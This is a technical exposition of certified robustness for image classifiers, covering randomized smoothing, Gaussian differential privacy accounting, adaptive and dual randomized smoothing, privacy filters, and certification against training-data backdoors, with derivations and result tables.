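If both images produce the same output distribution, the observer can do no better than raise the alarm at random with probability α. The trade-off function is then T(α) = 1 − α, which *Sharp Composition Bounds for Gaussian Differential Privacy via Edgeworth Expansion* (2020) calls perfect privacy. At the other extreme, T(α) = 0 for every α, and the observer can tell the two images apart without error.

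Dong's group define a mechanism's privacy by a function f that T must not fall below for any two neighbours, and they call this f-differential privacy. A pair (β, γ) is a special case in which f consists of straight lines. Each such pair describes part of the true curve, and all the pairs together determine it exactly.

For two Gaussian distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and μ, the best test raises an alarm when the output exceeds some threshold t. A false-alarm rate of α requires t = Φ⁻¹(1 − α). If the mean is really μ, the output stays below t with probability Φ(t − μ), so the trade-off function is

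G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which also gave the tight smoothing radius, guarantees that no other test does better. A mechanism is μ-Gaussian differentially private (μ-GDP) if its trade-off function is at least G_μ for every pair of neighbours.

Smoothing fits this description directly, because the clouds of noisy copies around x and x + δ differ only along the direction of δ. Dividing distances in that direction by σ leaves two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means ‖δ‖/σ apart. For all perturbations up to size r, the leakage is therefore at most

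μ = r/σ

Suppose r = 0.5 and σ = 1, so μ = 0.5. An observer who accepts 5% false alarms raises the alarm when the noisy image lies more than 1.645 units from x in the direction of δ. The perturbation already moves the image 0.5 units in that direction, so the noise must add more than 1.145 units, which happens about 13% of the time. The observer therefore misses the perturbation about 87% of the time, even with full knowledge of the attack.

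### From leakage to the certified radius

Lyu and colleagues derive the certificate by treating the classifier as the observer's test. The mechanism again returns the base classifier's label for a noisy copy of the input, and T is now a lower bound on the mechanism's trade-off function for all perturbations up to size r.

One test raises the alarm whenever the label is not A. On the clean image, its false-alarm rate is at most 1 − pA. Its miss rate is the probability that the perturbed image gets label A. No test with a false-alarm rate of at most 1 − pA can have a miss rate below T(1 − pA), so the perturbed image gets label A with probability at least T(1 − pA).

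A test that raises the alarm whenever the label is B has a false-alarm rate of at most pB. It must miss with probability at least T(pB), so B's probability on the perturbed image is at most 1 − T(pB). The smoothed label therefore cannot change if

T(1 − pA) ≥ 1 − T(pB)

This is their Proposition 2.1. For Gaussian noise, T is G_μ with μ = r/σ, and the condition becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ)

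Since Φ is strictly increasing, its arguments must satisfy the same inequality. The largest r that meets this condition is the standard radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

So far this only reproves a known result. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that someone still has to calculate the trade-off function, for instance with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The privacy approach is still useful because Proposition 2.1 applies to any mechanism with a known limit on its leakage, including one that adapts to its input, and because privacy theory has rules for adding up leakage over several steps. The mechanism can also include training, and the 2026 paper certifies predictions against attackers who tamper with both the training data and the test image.

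### A choice made without noise

An adaptation rule is also a mechanism, and its output is the setting it produces. In the earlier one-number example, the rule set σ to 2 for the input 1.1 and to 0.25 for the input 0.3. An observer who sees σ knows which of the two inputs the system received. The observer makes no false alarms or misses, so T(α) = 0 for every α.

Putting this into Proposition 2.1 gives the condition 0 ≥ 1. It fails even if label A wins every vote, so this analysis gives no limit on how the final label may change.

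The size of the difference between outputs does not matter. If a perturbation moves a threshold from 0 to 0.001, an observer who sees the exact threshold can tell the inputs apart as surely as if it moved to 1,000. Dong and colleagues therefore say that a private mechanism is "necessarily randomized". A deterministic mechanism leaks less only if it returns the same output for neighbouring inputs.

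Noise elsewhere in the system does not help. Suppose a defence passes both an exact setting θ(x) and a noisy copy of the image to its classifier. The noisy copy alone has a leakage of r/σ, but the two together have a trade-off function of zero whenever the perturbation changes θ, because an observer can ignore the noisy copy and look only at θ.

The noise can reveal the setting even if it is hidden from the classifier. In the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison, σ was 0.5 for the clean image and 0.475 for the perturbed one. Even if the perturbation is too small to matter by itself, the difference in noise makes the two cases easy to distinguish. An observer who guesses that the image is perturbed when a noisy copy lies less than 27 units from x is wrong only about 2% of the time in each case. That is as much leakage as μ = 4, which would require a perturbation of size 2 if σ stayed at 0.5.

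A trade-off function of zero means that a later stage could respond to the change in any way, but it does not prove that an attack exists. For example, the anti-adversary defence produces different cleaned images for different inputs, yet its labels always match those of the static model. A deterministic choice is also harmless to the certificate where the choice stays constant, and Sun and colleagues proved that the ordinary radius is valid in that case.

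### One denoiser in two positions

Post-processing is any computation on a mechanism's output that does not use the input again. It cannot increase leakage, because an observer who has the noisy image can run the same computation and then apply any test that could be applied to the processed result.

This property explains why the position of a component can matter more than what it does. Take a denoiser D, a neural network that removes noise from images. A defender can place it after the smoothing noise:

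image → add noise → D → classifier

Everything applied after the noise is post-processing, so the leakage is still r/σ. The standard formula remains valid if the defender measures pA and pB on the final labels. The defender doesn't have to prove anything about the denoiser D, because a poor denoiser lowers the certified radius but cannot make the certificate false.

This arrangement, known as denoised smoothing, can increase the radius. If the denoiser raises pA from 0.9 to 0.99 at σ = 0.5, and the other labels share the rest, the radius grows from 0.64 to 1.16. The denoiser can also let a classifier trained without noise recognise noisy images. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proposed adding a separate autoencoder so that the original classifier could stay unchanged.

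The result is different if the same denoiser works on the received image before the noise:

image → D → add noise → classifier

The two Gaussian clouds now have their centres at D(x) and D(x + δ), so the leakage is

μ = ‖D(x + δ) − D(x)‖/σ

Neural networks can greatly magnify small changes. If D turns a perturbation of size 0.5 into a difference of size 5, then with σ = 1 the leakage rises from 0.5 to 5. An observer who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate then detects the perturbation 99.96% of the time instead of 13%.

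A certificate for this second arrangement needs a proven limit on the magnification, called the sensitivity of D. If D never enlarges a difference by more than a factor of L, the certified radius is the usual one divided by L. PixelDP can add its noise after the first layers of a network, so Lecuyer's group modified those layers to keep their sensitivity fixed. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that training a network for lower sensitivity lets the defender use less noise.

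The first arrangement also loses its guarantee if a later stage can use the original image. Many networks have skip connections, which carry data past some layers, and Lecuyer's group rule out any that run from before the noise to after it. The purifier TARO breaks this rule. Lyu and colleagues think extensions of their analysis could eventually cover purifiers, but a proof would have to account for every use of the image.

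### What the attacker already knows

A natural objection is that privacy protects secrets, but the attacker already has the image and designed the perturbation, so there seems to be nothing left to leak.

Leakage is a property of two probability distributions, and it measures how far a perturbation can move the mechanism's output distribution. The definition doesn't require the image to be secret. The imagined observer knows both candidate images and the whole mechanism, and lacks only the random draws and the knowledge of which image went in. Zhao calls this use of privacy "conceptual rather than sociological".

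The observer's test matters even if nobody runs it, because the rest of the system, like the observer, has only the mechanism's output to work from. Since low leakage rules out good tests, it also rules out a base classifier whose labels change sharply under the perturbation, because that classifier would itself be a good test.

The noise must be unpredictable. If the attacker knows the draw in advance, each image gives a single known output, and the trade-off function for two images is zero whenever their outputs differ.

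### How much noise is enough

Adding some noise to a choice does not guarantee low leakage. The earlier rule sets a threshold at 3 − 3x, so a perturbation of size 0.5 moves the threshold by 1.5. If the defender adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the threshold, the leakage is 1.5, three times as high as when the same noise is added to the input. If the defender adds a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to the threshold, the possible thresholds for the two inputs do not overlap, so the trade-off function is still zero.

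A certificate can tolerate more leakage when label A has a larger lead. For each level of leakage, the table shows the lowest pA that still gives a certificate when the other labels share the remaining probability. The last column summarises how well Dong et al. think each level protects personal data.

| Leakage μ | Detection at 5% false alarms | Lowest pA for a certificate | As protection for personal data |
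|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 69.1% | reasonable |
| 1 | 26% | 84.1% | borderline |
| 3 | 91% | 99.87% | basically none |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 99.9999999% | almost nothing promised |

A mechanism can therefore be useless for privacy and still support a certificate. At μ = 3, an observer usually detects the perturbation, but a label that starts with 99.9% of the votes is certain to keep a majority. At μ = 0.5, leakage is low, but a label with 60% of the votes gets no certificate because the vote is too close.

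Changing the type of noise can bring only limited improvement, at least for perturbations with an L2 limit. Zheng and colleagues proved a lower bound on the noise that any method of this kind must add to reach a given level of robustness, as measured by a quantity based on Rényi divergence. Gaussian noise exceeds this bound only by a factor that grows like √(log d), where d is the number of pixel values.

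### Robust labels without low leakage

Low leakage is sufficient for a certificate when the lead is large enough, but not necessary. For example, a classifier that outputs 1 for positive numbers and 0 for all others gives the same output at x = 1 under any change smaller than 1, even though it uses no noise and an observer who sees the number can detect any change.

Some certificates for neural networks work in the same way. Suppose a network computes a score for each label, and A's lead over every other label changes by at most L per unit of perturbation. If the lead is greater than L·r, no perturbation up to size r can change the label. The scores may still reveal the perturbation exactly, so their trade-off function can be zero. This kind of proof requires analyzing the network's internal calculations, and Zhao notes that simple bounds on L for a whole network are often much too loose.

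Robustness can also imply privacy. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a label that is certified, with confidence 1 − α, to be constant within a radius R of the input. It proves that someone who sees only this label gains an advantage of at most α/2 in telling the true input from any other input within that radius. The label's stability therefore protects the person who submitted the input, whereas PixelDP limits the leakage of an intermediate result to prove that the label is stable.

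One test of the idea used randomized smoothing. In an attack that tries to reconstruct typical faces from a classifier's labels, smoothing cut the success rate from 73% to 4%. At a setting where 21% of attacks succeeded, the smoothed classifier was 98.4% accurate. A common method that adds noise during training was 61.7% accurate at a comparable level of protection. Smoothing did not prevent an attacker from training a copy of the model on its outputs from many queries. The formal guarantee also holds only within the certified radius, so it offers little protection to someone whose data lie close to the boundary between two labels.

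## Adapting on noisy measurements and adding up the leakage

An adaptation rule that uses only a noisy copy of the image is post-processing, so it adds no leakage. But the system usually has to use the image itself again to apply the adaptation, and each further use leaks a little more about whether the image is perturbed. If Gaussian noise is added to the image each time, the leakage adds up by a simple rule, and the total gives a certified radius for the whole adaptive system.

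### Two noisy looks at one image

Lyu and colleagues call their method Adaptive Randomized Smoothing. In its two-step version, the system adds Gaussian noise to the image and uses the noisy copy to compute a setting, such as a mask that hides part of the image. It then applies this setting to the original image, adds fresh noise, and gives both noisy images to the base classifier. The system repeats this procedure for every vote, so each vote may use a different setting.

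Suppose that step i adds noise of level σᵢ and does not magnify the perturbation first. For perturbations up to size r, its leakage is then at most μᵢ = r/σᵢ. Adaptive composition gives the total leakage μ of all the steps:

μ² = μ₁² + μ₂² + …

When the second step ignores the first, this follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The two noisy copies form one point in a space with twice as many dimensions. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, the perturbation shifts the mean of this point by μ₁ in the first half of the dimensions and by μ₂ in the second half. These shifts are at right angles, so the total distance is √(μ₁² + μ₂²).

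The rule also holds when the second step depends on the output of the first. Dong's group proved this for steps whose leakage is fixed in advance. *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Smith and Thakurta, 2022) gives a short proof of a more general result by showing that a single Gaussian number with leakage μ is enough to reproduce the outputs of all the steps.

Let b be 0 if the system received the clean image and 1 if it received the perturbed one. Take the number W = bμ + Z, where Z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and draw a second noise value V of the same kind. For two steps, their construction amounts to

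W₁ = (μ₁W + μ₂V)/μ

W₂ = (μ₂W − μ₁V)/μ

W₁ and W₂ have means bμ₁ and bμ₂, and both have standard deviation 1. Their noise is independent because the contributions of Z and V to the covariance cancel. They therefore behave exactly like two separate measurements with leakage μ₁ and μ₂.

Random post-processing of W₁ can imitate any first step that leaks at most μ₁. Whatever the first step outputs, the second step leaks at most μ₂, so post-processing of W₂ can imitate it too. The complete output is then post-processing of W alone, so its leakage cannot exceed μ.

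The certificate follows in one line. With k steps,

μ = r · √(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σₖ²) = r/σ_c, where σ_c = 1/√(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σₖ²)

This is the leakage of ordinary smoothing at the noise level σ_c. The earlier condition on trade-off functions therefore gives the usual radius with σ_c in place of σ:

R = (σ_c/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

This is Lyu and colleagues' Theorem 2.3. pA and pB are probabilities over the whole procedure, including the random choice of setting. When the system receives x + δ, it computes the setting from a noisy copy of that input. The leakage bound already includes any resulting change in the setting, so the certificate covers the deployed predictor.

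### The price of a first look

A system that doesn't adapt could average the same k noisy measurements. The best average weights each one in proportion to 1/σᵢ², which leaves noise with a standard deviation of exactly σ_c. The static system therefore has the same radius as the adaptive one at the same pA and pB. Lyu and colleagues conclude that taking the measurements reduces the radius, but letting later ones depend on earlier ones doesn't reduce it further.

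A first look still uses up part of the noise budget. To keep the combined noise at a chosen level σ, the defender has to make the second look noisier:

σ₂ = 1/√(1/σ² − 1/σ₁²)

An equal split sets both σ₁ and σ₂ to √2·σ.

If the defender instead adds a first noisy measurement and leaves the second unchanged, the radius shrinks. The table shows this for σ₂ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. The last column gives the pA that would restore the original radius, with pB = 1 − pA.

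| Noise in the first look, σ₁ | Combined noise level, σ_c | Certified radius | pA needed for a radius of 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no first look | 0.50 | 0.64 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 90.7% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 96.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | over 99.99999999% |

A first look with σ₁ = 1 is worthwhile if it raises pA above 92.4%. With σ₁ = 0.1, no improvement in the classifier can make up the loss in practice, because the radius would be only about 0.37 even if all 100,000 votes agreed.

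As the noise level σ₁ of the first measurement approaches zero, 1/σ₁² grows without limit and the radius shrinks to zero, however much noise the second measurement adds. With no noise in the first measurement, the adaptation is deterministic, and the theorem does not cover it.

### A mask against L∞ attacks

Ordinary smoothing is weak against L∞ attacks because it certifies an L2 radius, which must be divided by √d to get an L∞ radius. For a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 0.64 becomes an L∞ radius of 0.012, about three brightness levels. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same L2 radius becomes less than half a level. Lyu and colleagues cite several proofs that no noise distribution in a large family can avoid this dependence on √d.

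Their system uses the first look to find the parts of the image that matter. A small neural network receives the noisy copy and gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. These weights form the mask w. The second step multiplies the original image by the mask and adds noise at the level

σ₂ · ‖w‖₂/√d

If every weight is 1, this equals σ₂. If the mask keeps one ninth of the pixels at full strength and removes the rest, the noise falls to a third of σ₂.

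The noise level now depends on the input, but the leakage limit does not. An attacker who can change each value by at most r can move the masked image by an L2 distance of at most ‖w‖₂·r. Dividing this by the noise level gives

μ₂ = (‖w‖₂ · r)/(σ₂ · ‖w‖₂/√d) = r√d/σ₂

The mask cancels out, so the defender knows the limit before seeing any image. The first look has a leakage of r√d/σ₁, and the certified L∞ radius is

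R∞ = (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) / (2√(d(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)))

Before classification, the system combines the two noisy copies pixel by pixel, weighting them to minimize the noise. Suppose the total budget is σ = 0.5, split equally, and the mask keeps one ninth of the pixels. The combined noise is about 0.22 on the pixels the mask keeps and 0.71 on those it removes, compared with 0.5 everywhere in ordinary smoothing. The relevant part of the image is therefore less noisy for the same total budget.

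The mask brings no such benefit against attackers with an L2 limit. They can put the whole perturbation on the pixels that the mask keeps, so masking does not reduce how far they can move the image, and the defender has no grounds for lowering the noise. An L∞ limit prevents this because it applies to each pixel separately, so an attacker cannot use a hidden pixel's allowance on a visible one.

### Results on three kinds of image

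Lyu's group first tested the method on a benchmark designed to suit it. They placed each 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image at a random position along the edge of a larger background photograph. The background contains no useful information but raises d, which weakens L∞ certificates. The adaptive system had the same total noise budget as ordinary smoothing, split equally between its two steps.

The table shows accuracy on unaltered images, averaged over three training runs. Comparing against the fixed mask shows how much of the benefit comes from masking alone, without adapting to the image.

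| Method | 32 × 32 (no background), σ = 0.25 | 96 × 96, σ = 0.25 | 96 × 96, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 70.6% | 65.3% | 33.8% |
| Fixed mask, learned in training | 73.9% | 71.8% | 36.9% |
| UniCR, noise shape learned in training | 69.8% | 68.8% | 41.3% |
| Noise level set by distance to training images (Súkeník and colleagues) | 68.6% | 45.5% | 10.4% |
| Adaptive mask | 72.6% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

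At the largest image size and σ = 1, the adaptive mask reached 56.3% accuracy, compared with 41.3% for the next-best method. At σ = 1.5, it reached 39.1%, compared with 31.0%. The scheme from Súkeník's group scored 10.4% at 96 × 96 with σ = 1, no better than guessing, but Lyu and colleagues could not get it to train properly there, so that score is not a fair measure of its potential.

On plain CIFAR-10 images, which contain little for a mask to hide, the fixed mask did slightly better than the adaptive one at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, but these differences are uncertain because the tests used only 200 images. On all 10,000 test images, the adaptive system scored 77.7% at σ = 0.25, compared with 77.2% for ordinary smoothing with better-tuned training.

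The reported gains at intermediate image sizes are less certain. For 64 × 64 images with σ = 0.5, the main results list 69.9% for the adaptive mask and 62.5% for the fixed one, a lead of 7.4 points. The appendix lists 65.4% and 64% for the same setting, a lead of only 1.4 points.

A more natural test was to classify whether a person's mouth was slightly open in face photographs from the CelebA dataset. Lyu's group cropped each photograph at random to 160 by 160 pixels, so the mouth could appear almost anywhere. A fixed mask was therefore of little use, and training left it almost fully transparent. The adaptive mask learned to focus on the area around the mouth.

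At σ = 0.5, accuracy on unaltered photographs rose from 91.0% with ordinary smoothing to 94.3%. Certified accuracy improved much more, from 45.0% to 79.3% at an L∞ radius of 0.004, which is about one brightness level. At σ = 1 and a radius of 0.008, it rose from 21.3% to 49.3%. Lower noise on the relevant pixels makes the votes closer to unanimous, which enlarges the certified radius even for images that ordinary smoothing already labels correctly.

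On unmodified ImageNet photographs, the gains were small. With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy at radius 0.001 rose from 48.9% to 50.5%. That radius is about a quarter of the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. With σ = 1 and a radius of 0.005, certified accuracy rose from 21.7% to 23.1%. These figures come from training the mask network and the classifier together. Training only the mask network for an existing classifier left certified accuracy close to that of ordinary smoothing.

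The results suggest that adapting helps most when the label depends on a small part of the image that can appear in different places. Adapting also makes certification slower, taking about 26 seconds for one 32 by 32 image, compared with 12 for ordinary smoothing.

### Choosing the noise along the way

The adaptive mask changes the noise level without changing the leakage limit of the second step. A defender may want more freedom, for instance to measure doubtful images more precisely than clear ones. The leakage of each later step would then depend on earlier outputs, and Theorem 2.3 would no longer apply because it requires every σᵢ to be fixed in advance.

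*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to study this problem. One of its examples is a program that repeatedly queries a database, receives noisy answers, and stops as soon as an answer exceeds a threshold. Nobody can give a useful limit on its total leakage beforehand, because it might run for a very long time.

It is tempting to wait until the program stops and then apply the composition rule to the steps it actually took. Rogers and colleagues showed that this is valid for the simplest rule, which just adds up the two parameters of standard differential privacy. It fails for a sharper rule that gives better totals over many steps. They therefore proposed two tools:

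- A privacy filter has a limit fixed in advance and halts the sequence before the total exceeds it.
- A privacy odometer keeps a running upper bound on the leakage, with no limit fixed in advance.

They also proved that an odometer sometimes has to give a looser bound than a filter.

For Gaussian leakage, the filter is as simple as one could hope. The defender fixes μ, and before each step the filter checks whether

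μ₁² + … + μₜ² ≤ μ²

would still hold after that step. If not, it refuses the step. Smith and Thakurta proved that the whole sequence then has a leakage of at most μ, even if every μᵢ after the first depends on earlier outputs. Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela proved the same result independently in *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022).

The two-step construction above shows why this freedom does not increase the total leakage. W₂ is what remains of the original number W after the first answer. Its noise is independent of that answer, and its leakage is exactly the unused part of the budget, √(μ² − μ₁²). The system can therefore choose how much of the remaining budget to use based on the first answer, and then divide W₂ in the same way.

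To certify an adaptive classifier, the defender chooses a total noise level σ and ensures that 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … does not exceed 1/σ² in any run. The usual formula then gives the certified radius for σ. A run that stops early does not get a larger radius, because the proof relies on the limit 1/σ², not on the sum that run reaches.

Two studies from 2026 show that this result depends on Gaussian accounting. In *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) examined the obvious generalization, a filter that combines the exact trade-off functions of the steps taken so far and stops when the combined function falls below a preset curve. They proved that this filter can allow more leakage than its limit.

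The problem arises when two possible next steps have trade-off functions that cross. One step may reveal more to an observer who tolerates few false alarms, and the other to an observer who tolerates many. An adaptation rule can use the first output to pick whichever step reveals more given that output. The combined leakage can then exceed the limit, even though it would have stayed within the limit if the defender had fixed either step beforehand.

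Tran and colleagues' counterexample uses Gaussian steps that ignore the input half the time. After a first step of strength 1.3, the system chooses either two steps of strength 2 or one of strength 0.1 and one of strength 10. The trade-off functions of these two options cross, which never happens with ordinary Gaussian steps because a larger μ means more leakage at every false-alarm rate.

Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) independently reached the same negative result in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*. They proved that, apart from some degenerate cases, exact filters work for every limit only if all possible combinations of steps can be ranked from least to most revealing. They also showed that, under the standard two-parameter definition of privacy, the true parameters exceed the intended ones by a factor that grows only slowly with the number of steps and the strictness of the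 limit. A defender who needs a sound certificate would have to include that factor.

### Guiding a denoiser with the image

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies a Gaussian filter to certify a purifier that uses the image many times. The purifier starts from pure noise and gradually turns it into a picture, using the received image as a guide, rather than adding noise to the received image and then removing it.

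At each step, the diffusion model predicts a clean picture x̂ from its current noisy one. The system moves this prediction part of the way towards the received image x:

(1 − s)x̂ + sx

Here s sets the strength of the guidance. The system mixes the result with the current noisy picture and adds fresh noise before the next step. Only the term sx depends on the received image, and the noise is added to that term, so each guided step is a Gaussian measurement with a known leakage.

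The diffusion model sets each pixel's noise level from the current picture, so the leakage of a step depends on earlier outputs. The system therefore keeps a separate budget for each pixel. Once the budget runs out, the system finishes the picture without using the received image again, which is post-processing. If the perturbation changes pixel i by rᵢ, that pixel's leakage is at most rᵢ/σ. Summing the squares of these bounds over the pixels gives r²/σ², which yields the ordinary L2 radius for noise level σ.

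Shpilevskiy's group tested the method on 250 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, with 20 denoising steps. The table shows certified accuracy at radius 0, the share of photographs for which the system returned the correct label with statistical confidence. In the rows marked "five votes", the system completes each noisy picture five times and takes the majority label as a single vote. DensePure also denoises in several steps, but it does not use the received image again after adding the initial noise.

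| Method | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise once, denoise in one step | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure | 57.6% | 40.0% | 25.6% |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| Guided denoising | 58.8% | 40.8% | 27.6% |
| Guided denoising, five votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |
| Guided denoising, finished in one step | 61.2% | 44.8% | 31.2% |

The simplest method did best at σ = 1, where one denoising step is usually enough. At higher noise levels, guided denoising with five votes did best, but it beat DensePure with five votes by only three photographs at σ = 1.5 and two at σ = 2, far too few to show that adapting to the image helped. Its larger gains over one-step denoising may be due more to the extra votes and denoising steps than to adapting.

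Shpilevskiy and colleagues note that guidance makes pictures more detailed but may change their content, so a blurry dog might become a sharp cat. Such errors don't invalidate the certificate.

The published pseudocode also mistakenly sets each pixel's starting budget to 1/σ, while the proof requires 1/σ². This makes the budget too large when σ is above 1. If the experiments used the same starting budget, the actual noise level would be only 1.22 where the table lists 1.5, and 1.41 where it lists 2. The method would then have had clearer images than its competitors at the settings where it came first, and its radii there would be too large. Correcting the starting budget would make the algorithm match the proof.

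### Attacks that begin during training

The same accounting can cover an attacker who tampers with both the training data and the test image. In a backdoor attack, the attacker inserts altered examples into the training set so that the trained model responds to a particular pattern, then adds that pattern to an input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* treats training as the first mechanism and the noisy measurement of the test image as the second, and combines their leakage in one certificate.

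One way to randomize training is to split the data into N parts and train a separate classifier on each. For every vote, the system picks one of these classifiers at random and shows it a noisy copy of the test image. If the attacker changes R training examples, at most R of the classifiers are affected. The picked classifier is therefore untouched with probability at least 1 − R/N, and in that case only the test perturbation matters. If T is the trade-off function of the test-time noise, the combined function is

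T_c(α) = (1 − R/N) · T(α/(1 − R/N))

for false-alarm rates α up to 1 − R/N, and zero above that.

With N = 100, σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certified radius for the test image is 0.64 if the training data is untouched. If the attacker may change five training examples, the radius falls to 0.59, and with 20 changes it falls to 0.42. With 40 changes, there is no certified radius, because the affected classifiers alone could remove label A's majority.

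The other method is DP-SGD, a standard way to train models privately. At each step, the program selects a small random batch of examples, limits each example's influence on the update, and adds Gaussian noise. Random selection makes the leakage non-Gaussian, so the sum of squares is no longer exact. The framework instead computes the smallest γ for every β in the standard privacy definition and combines the steps numerically. This is valid without a filter because the defender fixes every step's leakage in advance.

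In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each step used about 128 of the 50,000 training images, and the noise was three times the maximum influence of one example. Each step therefore behaves much like a Gaussian measurement with a noise level of about 1,170. By the sum of squares, ten passes through the data, or about 3,900 steps, leak roughly 0.053 in total for each changed example. In the example with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, ten changed examples would reduce the test radius from 0.64 to about 0.58, and 25 would reduce it to zero.

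These certificates take a lot of compute with DP-SGD, because the defender has to train many models to estimate pA and pB over the randomness of training. For an attacker who can add or remove R examples, the program must also check R + 1 combinations of additions and removals. Lyu and colleagues suggest that DP-SGD could help certify defences that retrain a model on the test input. Each update would be another noisy measurement of the image, and its leakage would count towards the same total.

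## Certifying that the choice itself does not change

A leakage budget shrinks the certified radius of every input, even when no allowed perturbation would alter the adaptation. A defender can avoid this reduction by proving that the adaptation rule makes the same choice for every input within some distance of x. The system then behaves like a static classifier against any attacker who stays within that distance.

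### The smaller of two radii

Suppose the rule provably picks the same noise level for every input within a distance R_σ of x, and the ordinary certificate at that noise level has radius R_c. For any perturbation smaller than both,

G(x + δ; σ(x + δ)) = G(x + δ; σ(x)) = G(x; σ(x))

The left equality holds because the choice is constant, and the right one is the theorem of Cohen and colleagues. Sun and colleagues prove this as Theorem 4.1 of *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, which states that the deployed label stays the same within the smaller of R_σ and R_c. Outside that distance, there is no limit on how abruptly the rule may change. Sun and colleagues also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

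The theorem corrects the false certificates in the earlier one-number example, where the rule switches from σ = 0.25 to σ = 2 at about 0.37. The input 1.1 has an ordinary radius of 0.86 but lies 0.73 from the switch, so its certificate shrinks to 0.73. The input 0.3 has an ordinary radius of 0.70 but lies 0.07 from the switch, so its certificate shrinks to 0.07. Both new certificates equal the deployed predictor's true radii.

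Proving R_σ is the hard part when the rule is a neural network. Exact verification methods require a lot of computation and scale poorly to large networks. Storing earlier answers, as Alfarra and colleagues do, makes the results depend on query order. Sun's group instead applied randomized smoothing to the rule.

### A vote on the noise level

In Dual Randomized Smoothing, the adaptation rule is a smoothed classifier whose labels are noise levels. On CIFAR-10, it chooses among σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The system adds noise at a fixed level σ_e to many copies of the image, and a small network, the selector, predicts a noise level for each copy. The share of copies assigned the most common level gives R_σ by the usual formula. The system then adds noise at that level to new copies of the image and classifies them, which gives the label and R_c.

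The experiments used σ_e = 1 because a selector with less noise than the classifier could limit the final radius even when all the selector's votes agreed. All the votes on the label use the same noise level, whereas Adaptive Randomized Smoothing computes a new setting for every vote.

Each vote is a random sample, so either radius may be too large by chance. If each certificate fails with probability at most 0.0005, the chance that at least one fails is at most 0.001, even if the failures are correlated. Lowering the limit for each certificate from 0.001 to 0.0005 has little effect on the radius. With σ = 1, 100,000 votes and 99% agreement, it reduces R_c from 2.2900 to 2.2877.

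To train the selector, Sun's group estimated the certified radius Rᵢ of each training image at every available noise level σᵢ, using 100 votes per level. They then set the target probability of each level to

exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) + …)

If an image has radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three levels, the target for the middle level is 71%. With radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the target is only 36%, because choosing another level would reduce the radius by just 0.1.

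The selector also has to give the same answer on different noisy copies, or R_σ will be small. Sun's group therefore added a penalty for inconsistent votes. With the penalty, the selector picked the best noise level less often, but R_σ limited the final radius for fewer images. Poor training of the selector can shrink the certified radii, but it doesn't make the certificates false.

### Why the dimension limit does not apply

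Súkeník and colleagues showed that, for a large image, a difference of a few percent between the noise levels at x and x + δ can rule out a certificate. Within R_σ the two levels are equal, so this limit does not apply to images of any size.

Sun and colleagues instead attribute the limit to proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and say they avoid it by using Lipschitz continuity, which restricts how fast a function can change. But the proof of their Theorem 4.2, the version that allows for sampling errors, needs only a valid certificate at one fixed noise level. The Neyman–Pearson proof by Cohen's group provides such a certificate with the same radius.

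The Lipschitz argument also fails where the noise level changes. It relies on σΦ⁻¹(pA) changing by at most ‖δ‖, which holds while σ is fixed. In the one-number example, this quantity jumps from −0.63 to 0.63 at the switch, however small the perturbation. The limit comes from explicit worst-case classifiers whose labels do change, so no other proof technique could certify them from the same information. Dual Randomized Smoothing avoids the limit by adding information, a proof that the noise level is constant.

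### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Sun's group compared their system with fixed noise levels and with an earlier adaptive method from *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023), which tries noise levels from highest to lowest. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. "Tuned" means that the developers also retrained the classifier or the denoiser for the adaptive method.

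| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 68.3% | 41.3% | 12.7% | 3.5% |
| Jeong and Shin, tuned | 76.5% | 39.2% | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing, tuned | 70.5% | 45.3% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

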